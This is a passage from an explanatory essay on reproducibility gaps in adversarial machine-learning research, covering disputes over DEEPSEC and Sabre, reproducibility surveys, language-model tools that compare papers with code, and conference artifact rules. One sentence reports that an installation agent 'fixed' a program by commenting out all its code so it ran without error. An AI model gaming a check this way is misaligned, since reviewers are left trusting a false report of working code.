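Carlini and the DEEPSEC team also disagreed about what the platform had tested. DEEPSEC created adversarial examples on an undefended model and tried them on the defended ones. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), another discussion on the code page, the team replied that their paper states early on that the attacker knows the model but not any defence, and that nobody can prove a particular adaptive attack is the best one. Carlini wanted the condition about the attacker's knowledge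 repeated in the abstract and beside every general conclusion. He reported that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full knowledge.

It is unclear whether the team fixed the training loss. The *DEEPSEC* repository was last changed on 21 May 2019, two months after Carlini's reply, and has 15 open issues, according to the directory Ecosyste.ms. In the README, the team says it restructured all the code to make it more readable and adaptable, but doesn't mention the loss.

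An attack paper could inherit this problem without its authors knowing. If they took a defended model from DEEPSEC and cited Madry and colleagues for the method, a reader who followed the citation would rebuild a different and probably stronger defence. The attack might then fail, and the reader could wrongly blame the attack. To avoid this mistake, the reader has to find out whose implementation the authors used, as well as whose method they cited.

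Carlini considers new implementations valuable for checking published results, but asks that researchers compare them with existing ones afterwards. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a later comparison of attacks and defences, cites his critique and lists its use of original source code among the differences between its platform and DEEPSEC.

### Programs that no longer run

Even an exact copy of the right code depends on other software, which changes. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, tried to confirm results from a survey of certified robustness published only a year earlier. A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration to an input, up to a given size, can change the model's answer. The survey came with VeriGauge, a public toolkit for running many such defences, which included installation scripts and documentation.

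The installation scripts required packages that were outdated or incompatible with current systems, so Moulton and colleagues had to find several by hand. The code used a part of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, that version 2 had removed. Version 1 would not run on Python 3.8 or later, so they installed Python 3.7 alongside the system's own version. The toolkit then couldn't use their graphics card, because the card's software was too new. They eventually obtained an older computer with the type of card the survey had used for its MNIST tests.

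The program ran out of memory on that computer. The team gave it all 16 GB available and then 64 GB of disk space as extra memory, but it tried to allocate 18.5 GB on a graphics card with 8 GB. They finally got 16 of the original tests to run, "more or less", by running small parts of the experiment separately.

Moulton and colleagues may have repaired an unrelated package because of its name. The toolkit required `cdd`, which failed to install because it contained a line written for Python 2, so they corrected that line. The project they cite for `cdd` is a tool for moving between folders, which a robustness toolkit is unlikely to need. Their final package list also includes `pycddlib`, a geometry library that programs load under the name `cdd`, so the package the toolkit needed may already have been on the list.

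The tests that ran didn't all match the survey. For one network type, Moulton and colleagues compared five accuracy figures, whose labels suggest versions of the network trained in different ways:

| Label | Original | Rerun | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05% | 95% | 0.05 |
| Adv1 | 98.00% | 98% | 0 |
| Cadv1 | 96.89% | 96% | 0.89 |
| Adv3 | 83.27% | 78% | 5.27 |
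| Cadv3 | 35.87% | 28% | 7.87 |

Moulton and colleagues attribute the gaps to changes in software and call some of them profound. But all the rerun figures are whole percentages, which suggests a test on only 100 images. With that many images, the standard error is √(0.8327 × 0.1673 / 100), or about 3.7 percentage points, for a true accuracy of 83.27%, and about 4.8 points for 35.87%. The two largest gaps would then be 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. So although the study is strong evidence that the toolkit had become hard to run, it only weakly supports the claim that the toolkit now gives different answers.

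Software decay harms a reconstruction less than a rerun, because a reader can still trace a filter through source code that no longer runs. The reader mainly loses the settings that were left to library defaults. If a program calls a training function without specifying a step size, for example, the function uses the default of whichever library version is installed. The README for the fairness-poisoning code gives most library versions as ranges, so two installations could both satisfy it and still have different defaults.

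Moulton and colleagues suggest containers, which package a program with the exact versions of the software it needs. A container can't supply an old graphics card, and its contents still depend on the driver of the computer that runs it. They also warn that containers don't replace documentation. If a paper doesn't disclose its defence, readers could use a container to rerun the experiment perfectly for years and still not know which filter it used.

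### What the code could run and what the authors ran

A repository shows which experiments the code can run, usually many more than the paper reports. In the second release of Sabre, for example, the excerpt that Carlini published creates the defence with at least four settings, `eps`, `wave`, `use_rand` and `n_variants`. The new rounding step runs only if `eps` is greater than zero. A reader of the function would conclude that Sabre rounds its inputs, but an experiment that left `eps` at zero would have skipped the step. The name `use_rand` suggests that randomness is optional too. Only the commands or scripts that launched the experiments can show which settings produced a given number.

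The example commands released with a paper's code may not match its reported experiments. In an earlier draft of his DEEPSEC critique, Carlini lists several mismatches between DEEPSEC's table of settings and its code. For R+FGSM, an attack that takes a random step and then a step along the gradient, the table gives ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, while the README suggests ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5.

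The README and the table could describe two different attacks or the same attack in two notations. If the program treats α as a share of ε, the README's values of ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5 mean a random step of 0.05 followed by a gradient step of the remaining 0.05. The table could then be listing the sizes of these two steps. To find out how the program treats α, a reader would have to check the function that uses it, but that would show only what the README's command does.

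Saved results can provide more direct evidence than the attack function. DEEPSEC's repository has a folder for the adversarial examples its attacks generated. If the R+FGSM images from the reported experiment are there, a reader can subtract the originals to find the largest change to any pixel. A maximum near 0.1 would fit the two-step reading, while one near 0.05 would suggest that ε was the total limit.

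The draft also lists settings that the paper omits. The table doesn't give the number of steps for any gradient-based attack. For one attack, DEEPSEC defaults to 5 rounds of a search procedure, while the original code uses 10. A replicator who found no number in the paper might well use the original default and run a slightly different attack. Carlini notes that this setting usually makes little difference, but a reader can't know whether an unstated default matters without testing it.

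The fairness-poisoning code leaves the same uncertainty about its slab filter, since its example commands cover only a small part of the published experiments.

### When the paper and the code disagree

When a paper and its code conflict, a replicator has to choose which one defines the experiment. The argument for the code is that it produced the reported results. Code also shows details that a paper may leave vague, such as whether a filter removes clean points. It can also be right where the paper contains an error. For example, DEEPSEC's table gives the permitted pixel values for one attack as −0.5 to 0.5, but the code uses 0 to 1, which Carlini considers correct.

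This argument applies only to the code the authors ran, which may differ from the code they released. The Sabre authors said that their first release was incomplete. If so, it wasn't a full record of their experiments, and neither later release can be treated as one unless something links it to the published figures.

The case for letting the paper define the defence is that it contains the claim that reviewers assessed and other researchers cite. If the code defined the defence, authors could replace it after publication and keep the paper's acceptance and conclusions. Carlini faced this problem with Sabre, where each successful attack led to a new version that the reviewers hadn't seen described. A paper also explains what a method is for, and without that explanation a reader can't tell from the code whether something is a bug or a design decision.

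An error in an attack's code shows why neither a paper nor its code can simply overrule the other. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes attacks that were supposed to change each pixel by at most 8/255, a standard limit. Because of a bug, the code allowed changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the limit. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness. The code is more accurate about what was run, an attack that succeeded with larger changes than intended. But other researchers needed to know whether the attack worked at 8/255, and rerunning the faulty code could not have confirmed that, even if it reproduced the published numbers exactly.

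The paper is therefore the definitive record of what the authors claimed, but the code shows what they did if someone can tie it to the reported run. A replicator's report can differ depending on which one they follow.

A team that follows the code can report whether a particular version, identified by its Git commit, reproduces the published numbers. It can also describe the defence in that version and list the differences from the paper. But it can't conclude that the paper's method works, because it hasn't tested that method.

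A team that follows the paper can report whether the described method achieves the claimed result, along with every choice the team made where the description was incomplete. A result that falls short is evidence against the claim as written, but it doesn't show that the published numbers were miscalculated, because they may be accurate for a different defence.

Running both versions is more informative if the team has the resources. Testing Sabre with and without the rounding step, using a suitable attack for each, would have measured how much a component that the paper never mentioned contributed to the defence.

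A detail missing from a paper is easier to handle than a conflict between the paper and its code. Mehrabi and colleagues identify their filter only as B, so the slab filter in the code doesn't contradict the paper, and a replicator can report it as the filter in the released version. Their treatment of clean data is harder because the paper's equation and description conflict, so the code can match only one of them. The replicator should report results for both treatments and state which one the code uses.

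## How common are such gaps, and can language models detect them?

Nobody appears to have counted how many attack papers leave a defence undisclosed. Researchers have measured related problems: missing code, unstated settings, programs that don't run, and differences between papers and their code. Their figures show whether a gap like the one in the fairness-poisoning paper would be unusual, but not how often papers leave a defence undisclosed.

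### What surveys have counted

The closest survey covers backdoor attacks, which usually work by poisoning the training data and make a model misbehave only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 183 papers that propose defences against these attacks, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 80% of the papers came with source code. The survey recorded each paper's datasets, attacks, share of poisoned data and the defences used for comparison. The experimental set-ups were inconsistent, and hardly any papers tested their defence against an attacker who knew about it.

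This survey covered papers that propose defences, where the problem is rarest because such a paper is unlikely to leave its defence unnamed. A similar survey of attack papers would need one more column to record whether a reader could identify every defence used. Abad and colleagues have published their spreadsheet, which others could extend.

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined a much wider group of 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They checked whether each paper reported its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers in a network. Of the 744 papers, 312 reported all of them, 165 reported some and 267 reported none, so 58% omitted at least some hyperparameters.

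That percentage could be higher or lower than the share of papers with undisclosed defences. It could be too high because many of the papers don't attack models at all (some detect malware or guess passwords), and because it counts missing details that aren't defences, such as the number of layers. It could be too low because a paper that describes its own model completely counts as fully described even if it omits the filter the model was tested against.

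Code was available for only 298 of the papers (40%). Olszewski and colleagues tried to run all of it, following each README and allowing up to an hour for set-up and debugging. They trained models for at most ten hours and accepted a result within 5% of the published figure.

| Outcome | Share of the 298 repositories |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 56% |
| Ran, but lacked inputs or outputs needed for a comparison | 18% |
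| Ran and gave different results | 4% |
| Ran and gave the published results | 20% |

The paper puts the share of programs that ran at 44% in one place and 42% in another, and a later study quotes it as 46%. Whichever is right, only about 60 of the original 744 papers, or 8%, had code that ran within the time limits and reproduced the published results.

More patient researchers would probably have got more of the programs to run. But even the 20% of programs that succeeded may contain undisclosed defences, because the team compared their output with the published numbers and did not check whether the code was correct.

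Some of the smaller findings affect reconstruction by hand. The README provided the best evidence about the fairness-poisoning filter, but 13% of the repositories in this study had only a title in the README. Only 17% included a trained model, which is a serious gap when the defence is adversarial training.

In an older study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 from their text, without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%), counting a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims. Success was significantly more likely for papers that stated their hyperparameters, but not for papers with released code, which makes sense because releasing code does not fill gaps in the text.

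For 50 papers, Raff also emailed the authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied the missing details, although he points out that they may also have motivated him more. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

He recalled that missing settings were one of the main reasons for failure, but he kept no record of the reasons. He also failed with every fairness paper he tried. He warns against concluding much from this, since he worked alone and wasn't an expert in every topic.

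Even when a paper names its defence and releases code, others may be unable to run it. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected defences against evasion to test whether language models could break them. They used software to narrow about 612,000 papers to 1,652 that might propose such a defence, then manually selected 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from 46 papers (22%). Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions.

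The team stresses that the other 165 papers aren't necessarily wrong, and that in many cases it couldn't install the right software. The fall from 1,652 to 211 doesn't measure how many authors release code, because the team dropped near-duplicates. The team also warns that it may have run some of the 46 papers' defences with poor settings or in simplified form, so breaking one of these versions doesn't prove that the published defence fails.

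Coding agents, language models that can run programs and correct their own errors, now make it possible to check many more papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, as happened with the fairness-poisoning paper.

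The agents' task, set out in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, was to reproduce each paper's major claims. An agent could do this for an attack paper without identifying the defence.

### Tools that check whether code runs

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, 2026) built a toolkit to help conferences check the code that comes with papers. They tested most of it on the papers that Olszewski and colleagues had already examined by hand. The correct answer for each paper was whether its code had run from its instructions without further repair.

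The toolkit first rates how reproducible a paper looks. It runs a small language model on sample papers twice, once with a prompt describing work that is easy to reproduce and once with a prompt describing work that is hard to reproduce, and records the model's internal activations each time. It then finds the main direction in which the two sets of activations differ and scores a new paper by how far its activations lie along that direction.

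This stage passed 95% of the papers whose code had run, but it also passed almost all the others. The published percentages imply that it passed 124 of 130 papers and rejected six, three of which had working code. Its accuracy was 43%, the same as if it had passed every paper.

An agent then tries to install and run the code. It receives the paper, the repository and any instructions, runs commands in an isolated Linux system, reads the error messages and tries again. It set up 23 of the 82 artifacts (28%) that had run for the human testers.

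The agent also reported success with 46 artifacts that had not run for the human testers. Some of these may be real successes, because the agent could repair problems that the instructions didn't mention, but others may be false. During development, the agent once "fixed" a program by commenting out all of its code, so it finished without an error but computed nothing.

Together, the two stages correctly classified 72% of 126 papers. However, the code didn't run for 93 of the 126, so a tool that always answered "doesn't run" would have been right 74% of the time. The toolkit is therefore useful for the working installations and error logs it leaves for human reviewers, rather than for its verdicts.

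The toolkit's last part looks for common flaws in a paper's methods, such as an unsuitable threat model. It detected seven kinds of flaw with at least 90% accuracy, but an unnamed defence was not one of them. The dataset contained only 30 papers, ten of which were used to build the detector.

The 28% figure is a poor guide to current agents, because the installation stage used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A better agent would install more programs, but it still wouldn't find an undisclosed defence unless it also compared the code with the paper.

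### A test of comparing papers with code

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, measured how well language models detect discrepancies between papers and code. Their dataset contains 635 discrepancies, 92 real and 543 artificial.

The real discrepancies come from two sources. The first is GitHub, where programmers share code and users can report problems as "issues". The researchers collected 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers, used a small language model to pick out 232 that might describe a discrepancy, read those, and kept 59. The second source is a set of 171 replication reports, many of them from the ML Reproducibility Challenge, the series that produced the three replications of the fairness-poisoning paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these reports, and the researchers kept 65.

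Two language models then checked all 124 against the papers and code, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers, 42 found through GitHub and 50 through replication reports.

To get more examples and include fields such as physics and biology, the researchers asked GPT-5 to make small changes to the code of 204 other papers so that it no longer matched the text. A typical change added or removed a few lines.

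They divide discrepancies into three types. In a "difference", the code does something other than what the paper describes. In a "code omission", the paper describes a step that the code lacks. In a "paper omission", the code contains an important component that the paper doesn't mention. The definition excludes ordinary bugs, routine programming details and some mismatches in default settings.

The definition would probably sort the kinds of gap discussed earlier as follows:

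| Gap | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Sabre's code rounds pixel values, but the paper doesn't mention rounding | paper omission |
| The fairness-poisoning code contains a slab filter, but the paper calls it only "anomaly detector B" | paper omission |
| DEEPSEC trains on altered and unaltered images, but the method it names uses only altered ones | difference |
| A paper describes a filter that the repository doesn't contain | code omission |
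| A paper gives no removal fraction, and the program uses a default | probably excluded |

An undisclosed defence is therefore most often a paper omission. The fairness-poisoning paper fits that category less well than Sabre because it mentions some kind of detector.

The exclusion for default settings is a bigger problem. Suppose a paper reports removing 5% of the training data, but the released program removes 30% unless the user types another value. Under the definition, this isn't a discrepancy, because the user can select the published setting. If the paper gives no value, the exclusion doesn't quite apply, because there is no published setting to select. But the definition requires a missing component, and a number is hardly a component, so a model could get a perfect score on this test without ever reporting an unstated removal fraction.

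### Why omissions are the hardest to find

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models each paper and its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 46.7% of the real ones, or 43 of 92. The results by type combine real and artificial discrepancies:

| Model | Code omissions found | Differences found | Paper omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|
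| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 68.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 70.1% | 63.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.7% | 56.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61.2% | 45.5% | 40.9% |

These figures probably overstate how well the models detect paper omissions, since 64 of the 93 in the dataset are artificial. They may especially overstate the performance of GPT-5, which created the artificial discrepancies. It found 70.0% of those but only 41.3% of the real ones.

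The results by source also suggest that real omissions are harder to detect. Half of the discrepancies from replication reports are paper omissions, compared with about a tenth of those from GitHub. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found 36% of the discrepancies from replication reports and 59.5% of those from GitHub. Other differences between the two sources could explain part of the difference in detection rates.

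Paper omissions are difficult to detect because a model has no description to check the code against. If a paper describes a filter, a model can search the repository for it and report that it's missing or different. If the paper omits the filter, the model has to notice one line among thousands of details that nobody expects a paper to mention, such as file paths and progress messages, and judge that it matters scientifically.

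In one real example, the code squeezes two sets of numbers into the range from 0 to 1, but the paper places no limit on them. A reader of the paper would have no reason to look for this step. The same is true of Sabre's rounding. The phrase "anomaly detector B" is more helpful, because readers can at least infer from it that there is a filter to find.

Long inputs make the search harder. GPT-5 found 77.5% of discrepancies when all the relevant code was in the first 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) of its input, but only 50.7% when some of that code came after about 131,000 tokens. An attack repository with a lot of inherited code could easily cause this problem.

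The models may also have relied on memory. When the researchers supplied only the code, without the papers, the best eight models still found an average of 20.8% of the real discrepancies, compared with 39.9% when they had both. Summaries in the repositories may account for some of this, but most of the top models also did worst on papers from 2025, most of which were too recent to be in their training data. Their scores on older, well-known papers may therefore overstate how well they would do on a new attack paper.

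False alarms were less of a problem for the best models. The researchers checked 224 reported discrepancies that weren't in the dataset and found that 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were real, as were 85.7% of GPT-5's and 67.0% of GPT-OSS 20B's. Missed discrepancies are worse than false alarms because a reviewer can check a false alarm and dismiss it, but gets no warning of a missed discrepancy and may assume that the paper is complete.

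### Searching from the code towards the paper

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, argue that a single model tends to take claims from the paper and look for them in the code, which can't reveal a component that the paper never mentions. Their system, published in September 2026, searches in both directions and divides the work among several agents:

1. One agent lists the paper's claims, and another looks for the code that carries out each one. The second agent marks the claim as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found.
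2. Two more agents review these judgements for up to two rounds. They look for cases where the checker read more into the paper than it states, and make the description of the claim more precise.
3. Another agent goes through the repository and lists important steps that the paper's claims haven't already covered.
4. A further agent discards steps that don't matter to this particular paper and looks for the rest in the text. It reports any that it can't find as paper omissions.

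Step 4 is necessary because the importance of a piece of code depends on the paper. Rounding pixel values may be trivial in a program that sorts photographs, but it is essential in a defence against small changes to pixels.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on the 92 real discrepancies. "Found" below is the share of these that a system reported, and "correct" is the share of its reports that were right, leaving aside valid discrepancies that weren't in the dataset.

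| System | Found, GPT-5.4 | Correct, GPT-5.4 | Found, GPT-5.5 | Correct, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 64.1% | 93.7% |
| One agent, told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 64.1% | 86.8% |
| Several agents, without steps to limit false alarms | 75.0% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 79.1% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 82.6% | 96.2% |

Simply telling one agent to search in both directions helped little, and with GPT-5.5 it found no more discrepancies than before and raised more false alarms. Dividing the search among several agents uncovered many more discrepancies, but with GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the reports were wrong until Dude reviewed and filtered them. With only the filter removed, Dude found one more of the 92 discrepancies, but the share of correct reports fell from 93.7% to 74.3%.

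The largest improvement was on paper omissions, where Dude found 28.5 percentage points more than a single agent did, averaged over four models. The dataset contains only 29 real omissions, so this is about eight more omissions found.

The 46.7% that Baumgärtner and Gurevych reported is therefore out of date as a measure of what language models can do. GPT-5.5 working as a single agent found 64.1%, and stronger models have appeared since. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the studies used different models to judge the answers, and Liu and colleagues gave even the single agent tools for searching the code and the web. The GitHub issues and replication reports behind the dataset are public, so an agent with web access might have found some of the answers there. The comparison between Dude and the single agent is fairer, since both had the same tools.

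Dude still sometimes mistakes a demonstration notebook for the official experiment and reports a discrepancy that doesn't matter. It also missed a case where the code restricts numbers to between 0 and 1 but the paper's description doesn't. Baumgärtner and Gurevych apparently use the same case to illustrate a paper omission.

Dude's design could also cause it to miss a defence like the one in the fairness-poisoning paper. The paper claims that an anomaly detector limits where the poisoned points can go, and the code contains a slab filter, which is one kind of anomaly detector. Step 2 is partly meant to avoid reporting a discrepancy when the code implements one reasonable reading of a general claim, so it could mark this claim as matched. Step 3 might then skip the slab filter because the paper's claims already cover it. If so, Dude would be more likely to miss a vaguely described defence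 than one the paper never mentions. Running it on the fairness-poisoning code would show whether this happens.

Dude may be better at detecting unstated settings. The agent in step 3 is told to look for thresholds, script settings and rules for filtering samples, among other things, so its search would cover a default removal fraction. But the dataset wasn't designed to test this, so the 82.6% doesn't show how often Dude would succeed.

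A paper may still have an undisclosed defence when a detection tool reports nothing. Suppose that 30 of 100 attack papers have an undisclosed defence component, and that the tool produces no false positives. If it finds 46.7% of these components, it reports nothing for 86 papers, of which 16 (19%) still have the gap. If it finds 82.6%, it reports nothing for 75 papers, of which about five (7%) have the gap. The true risk would probably be higher in both cases, because these detection rates cover all three types of discrepancy and omissions are the hardest to find.

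Even a correct report would not complete the reconstruction, because a slab option in the code doesn't show whether the authors used it for a particular figure.

The same experiments provide the best available hint of how often papers and code disagree. Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted the discrepancies in 20 papers, including both those already known and those that three models found and people confirmed, but leaving out minor ones. They counted 129, or more than six per paper. The count was bound to be high, because a paper needed at least one known discrepancy to be in the dataset.

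Liu and colleagues did a similar count for 20 recent papers from two leading machine learning conferences, without starting from known discrepancies. They confirmed 55 discrepancies, nearly three per paper, and there may have been others that every system missed. Twenty papers are too few for a precise rate, and the count doesn't show how many of the discrepancies involved a defence. But if these papers are even roughly typical, attack papers probably often leave out some components of the defences in their code.

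## What would a poisoning or evasion study have to report?

Authors could prevent most of these gaps by describing the defence when they submit the paper. Leading conferences already ask for experimental details, code or both, but a paper can satisfy almost all of their rules without identifying its defence.

### What existing rules ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist about their paper and rejects submissions without one. McGill University's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) is an earlier checklist from the same effort. ACM awards badges to papers whose code and data pass certain checks, and IEEE S&P, the security conference that accepted the Sabre paper, offers similar badges for 2027. The 2027 USENIX Security Symposium requires an appendix about each paper's code and data, according to USENIX's *Announcement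 and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, offers advice that no conference has to enforce.

| Rule or advice | Clause that decides the matter | Could the defence stay undisclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | "The full details can be provided either with the code" | yes, if the details are in the repository |
| McGill University checklist, 2020 | "An explanation of any data that were excluded" | no, if the defence removes training data |
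| ACM badge for functional artifacts | "sufficient description provided to enable the artifacts to be exercised" | yes |
| IEEE S&P badge for functional artifacts, 2027 | "all of the key components described in the paper" | yes |
| USENIX open science appendix, 2027 | "describing the artifacts and how to access them" | yes |
| Carlini and colleagues, version of February 2019 | "Attack work should always evaluate defenses under the threat model the defense states" | yes, although the authors need to know what it is |

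The NeurIPS checklist comes closest to a general requirement. One question is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, "to the extent that it affects the main claims and/or conclusions", whether or not the code is released. Read strictly, this requires a paper to disclose the defence if its main claim is that an attack beats it. But the guidance on that question treats releasing code as a good way to comply, and the guidance on a second question, about experimental settings, lets authors provide the full details with the code. Authors who mention only an "anomaly detector B" could therefore answer yes to both questions if the slab filter is in their repository. Answering no isn't generally grounds for rejection, although NeurIPS warns that reviewers won't like it.

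Other parts of the checklist would help someone reconstruct a defence. NeurIPS asks for the exact command and environment, scripts that cover the baselines as well as the new method, and the version of any existing code that was reused. But NeurIPS's *Code and Data Submission Guidelines* only "strongly encourage" authors to submit code. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "superbly written" paper gives experts enough information to reproduce its results, which suggests that this level of detail is more an ideal than a minimum.

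The older checklist was stricter about sanitization. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how NeurIPS tried a first version on accepted papers in 2018 and required a revised one for all submissions in 2019. The April 2020 version asked authors to explain any excluded data and every preprocessing step. Sanitization excludes data, so authors who used it couldn't truthfully tick that box without describing their filter. Authors also had to list their results in the README with the exact command that produced each one. The 2026 checklist still asks for commands but has no separate line on excluded data.

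ACM's badges concern the code more than the text. A reviewer can "exercise" a program by typing `--use_slab` without learning what the option does. The badge for available artifacts is even easier to earn, because the data behind a paper's figures can be enough. ACM changed only the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so these definitions still apply.

Guidance published by secartifacts for the 2026 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium suggests that reviewers who rerun the code accept a number within 5% of the reported value. If one filter gave a test error of 20% and another gave 20.8%, a reviewer could run either and confirm the reported result.

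At IEEE S&P, evaluators check whether the artifact includes the components that the paper describes. They could therefore miss a step that appears in the code but not in the paper, such as Sabre's rounding.

USENIX's rules deal better with code that changes. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload their artifacts, which they can't alter during review. According to the 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX also checks that the public version matches the one submitted with the paper, and requires permanent storage instead of a GitHub page. None of these rules requires authors to state which defence the code contains.

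USENIX's separate instructions for machine learning papers require the threat model to describe the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. Authors might mention the defence when they describe the system, but the four requirements don't oblige them to. The 2027 symposium has also stopped accepting replication papers, so a team that reconstructs a defence has one fewer place to publish its findings.

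Other security conferences have similar requirements. The AsiaCCS 2027 *Call for Papers* requires an open science appendix, and the 2026 sample paper from ACM CCS contains one. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) report that all the top security conferences now have artifact policies. Adding a line to these appendices would therefore cover many of the relevant papers.

### Pitfalls that an undisclosed defence can hide

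In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors. Most of the papers used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. More than half had at least partly inappropriate threat models, meaning they didn't properly consider attacks on their own systems. The team recommends defining the threat model precisely, covering every stage from data collection to use, and assuming an attacker who adapts to the system.

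A defence can itself introduce data snooping, which means using information that wouldn't be available in practice and was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. For example, a defence might remove outliers using statistics from the whole dataset, including the test data. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 50 unusual test emails and 30 of the other 950, an error of 5%. If the defence also removes the unusual emails from the test set, the error falls to 30/950, or 3.2%, although the model hasn't improved.

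The second error is using the test data to choose settings. A researcher might try removal fractions of 1%, 5%, 10% and 30% and report only the one with the lowest test error, which makes the defence look better than a real defender could expect. In an attack paper, the researcher may be tempted to report the fraction at which the attack does the most damage.

Arp and colleagues couldn't always tell whether these errors had occurred. They marked papers "unclear from text" when, for instance, the authors didn't explain how they tuned their settings or split the data, even though the reviewers could consult appendices and released code. An undisclosed defence can therefore prevent readers from repeating an experiment or checking whether it was fair.

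### A minimum record of the defence

Eight items would prevent most of the failures described so far:

1. The name and source of the defence, including whose implementation the authors used. Someone who followed DEEPSEC's citation for adversarial training would have built a different defence from the one DEEPSEC tested.
2. The score function or algorithm, written out. "SVD" can mean a filter for training points or a way of simplifying a network.
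3. The threshold or strength, and how the authors chose it. Removing 5% of the data leaves an attacker much more room than removing 30%, and readers need to know whether the choice depended on the test results.
4. The data used to fit the defence. As Steinhardt and colleagues found, a filter that works well with the true class averages can fail badly with averages from poisoned data.
5. Where the defence acts. A filter used only while crafting poison limits the attacker but never cleans the training set.
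6. What the attacker knows about the defence. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier paper that used an attacker unaware of the defences only to show that some failed even then. Its authors regret not making this explicit, and now discourage others from citing it in support of such a weak test.
7. Results with no defence, both with and without the attack, alongside the same two results with the defence. If a filtered model has 15% error under attack but already had 14% without one, the attack added only one percentage point.
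8. The exact code version and launch command for each reported result. "We attacked Sabre" could refer to any of three releases.

A poisoning study also needs to report the fraction of points its filter removed, which is more informative than a distance threshold alone. A threshold of 4 units might remove 5% of one dataset and 40% of another. The study should also state whether the filter removed clean points before the final training and what share of the poison it caught. Suppose 60 poisoned points barely raise the error. If the filter caught 58 of them, the defence worked, but if it caught two, the poison was probably weak.

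An evasion study has to report its perturbation limit and the distance measure used for it. Carlini and colleagues illustrate two threat models with an overall (L2) limit of 1.5 and a per-pixel limit of 0.1. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so an attack can respect the per-pixel limit and still go well beyond the overall one.

If the defence is random, the study should report whether it makes a new random choice for every input and how many attempts the attacker gets. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the random choice is fixed, an attacker may be able to discover it. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defender adds the same random vector to every output, and an attacker can find that vector by subtraction.

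An evasion study should also report whether the attacker used the defence's own gradient, a substitute or no gradient. The wrong choice made Sabre's first release look secure.

The last item for evasion is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the defended model classifies correctly. Papers differ on whether an attack can "succeed" on an input that the model already misclassified. If an attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%, its success rate is 60% when measured over all inputs, but 50% when measured over only those the model originally classified correctly. A reader who knows the accuracy with and without the attack can calculate either rate.

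### A completed record

The record below describes an imaginary poisoning attack on a spam filter. Asterisks mark invented details, but the defence's name and formula come from Koh and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and source | L2 defence of Koh and colleagues, in the authors' own implementation* |
| Score function | straight-line distance from an email to the average of its class |
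| Threshold | removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class*, a fraction fixed before testing* |
| Data used to fit it | 1,940 clean and 60 poisoned emails together*, divided equally between two classes* |
| Where it acts | limits the poison during crafting, using clean averages*, then filters all training emails once before the final training* |
| Attacker's knowledge | the filter, removal fraction, clean training data, test data and training procedure* |
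| Clean emails removed | 88 of 1,940 (4.5%)* |
| Poison caught | 12 of 60 (20%)* |
| Test error without poison | 3.0% unfiltered, 3.4% filtered* |
| Test error with poison | 19% unfiltered, 15% filtered, using the same poisoned emails* |
| Code version | commit `4f1c2ab`* |
| Launch command | `python run.py --defence l2 --remove 0.05 --fit mixture --filter-clean`* |

The filter caught 12 of the 60 poisoned emails, even though all of them were within the limit when the attacker crafted them. This can happen because the defender recalculates the averages and threshold after the poison arrives. Without the number caught, a reader might assume that all 60 had survived.

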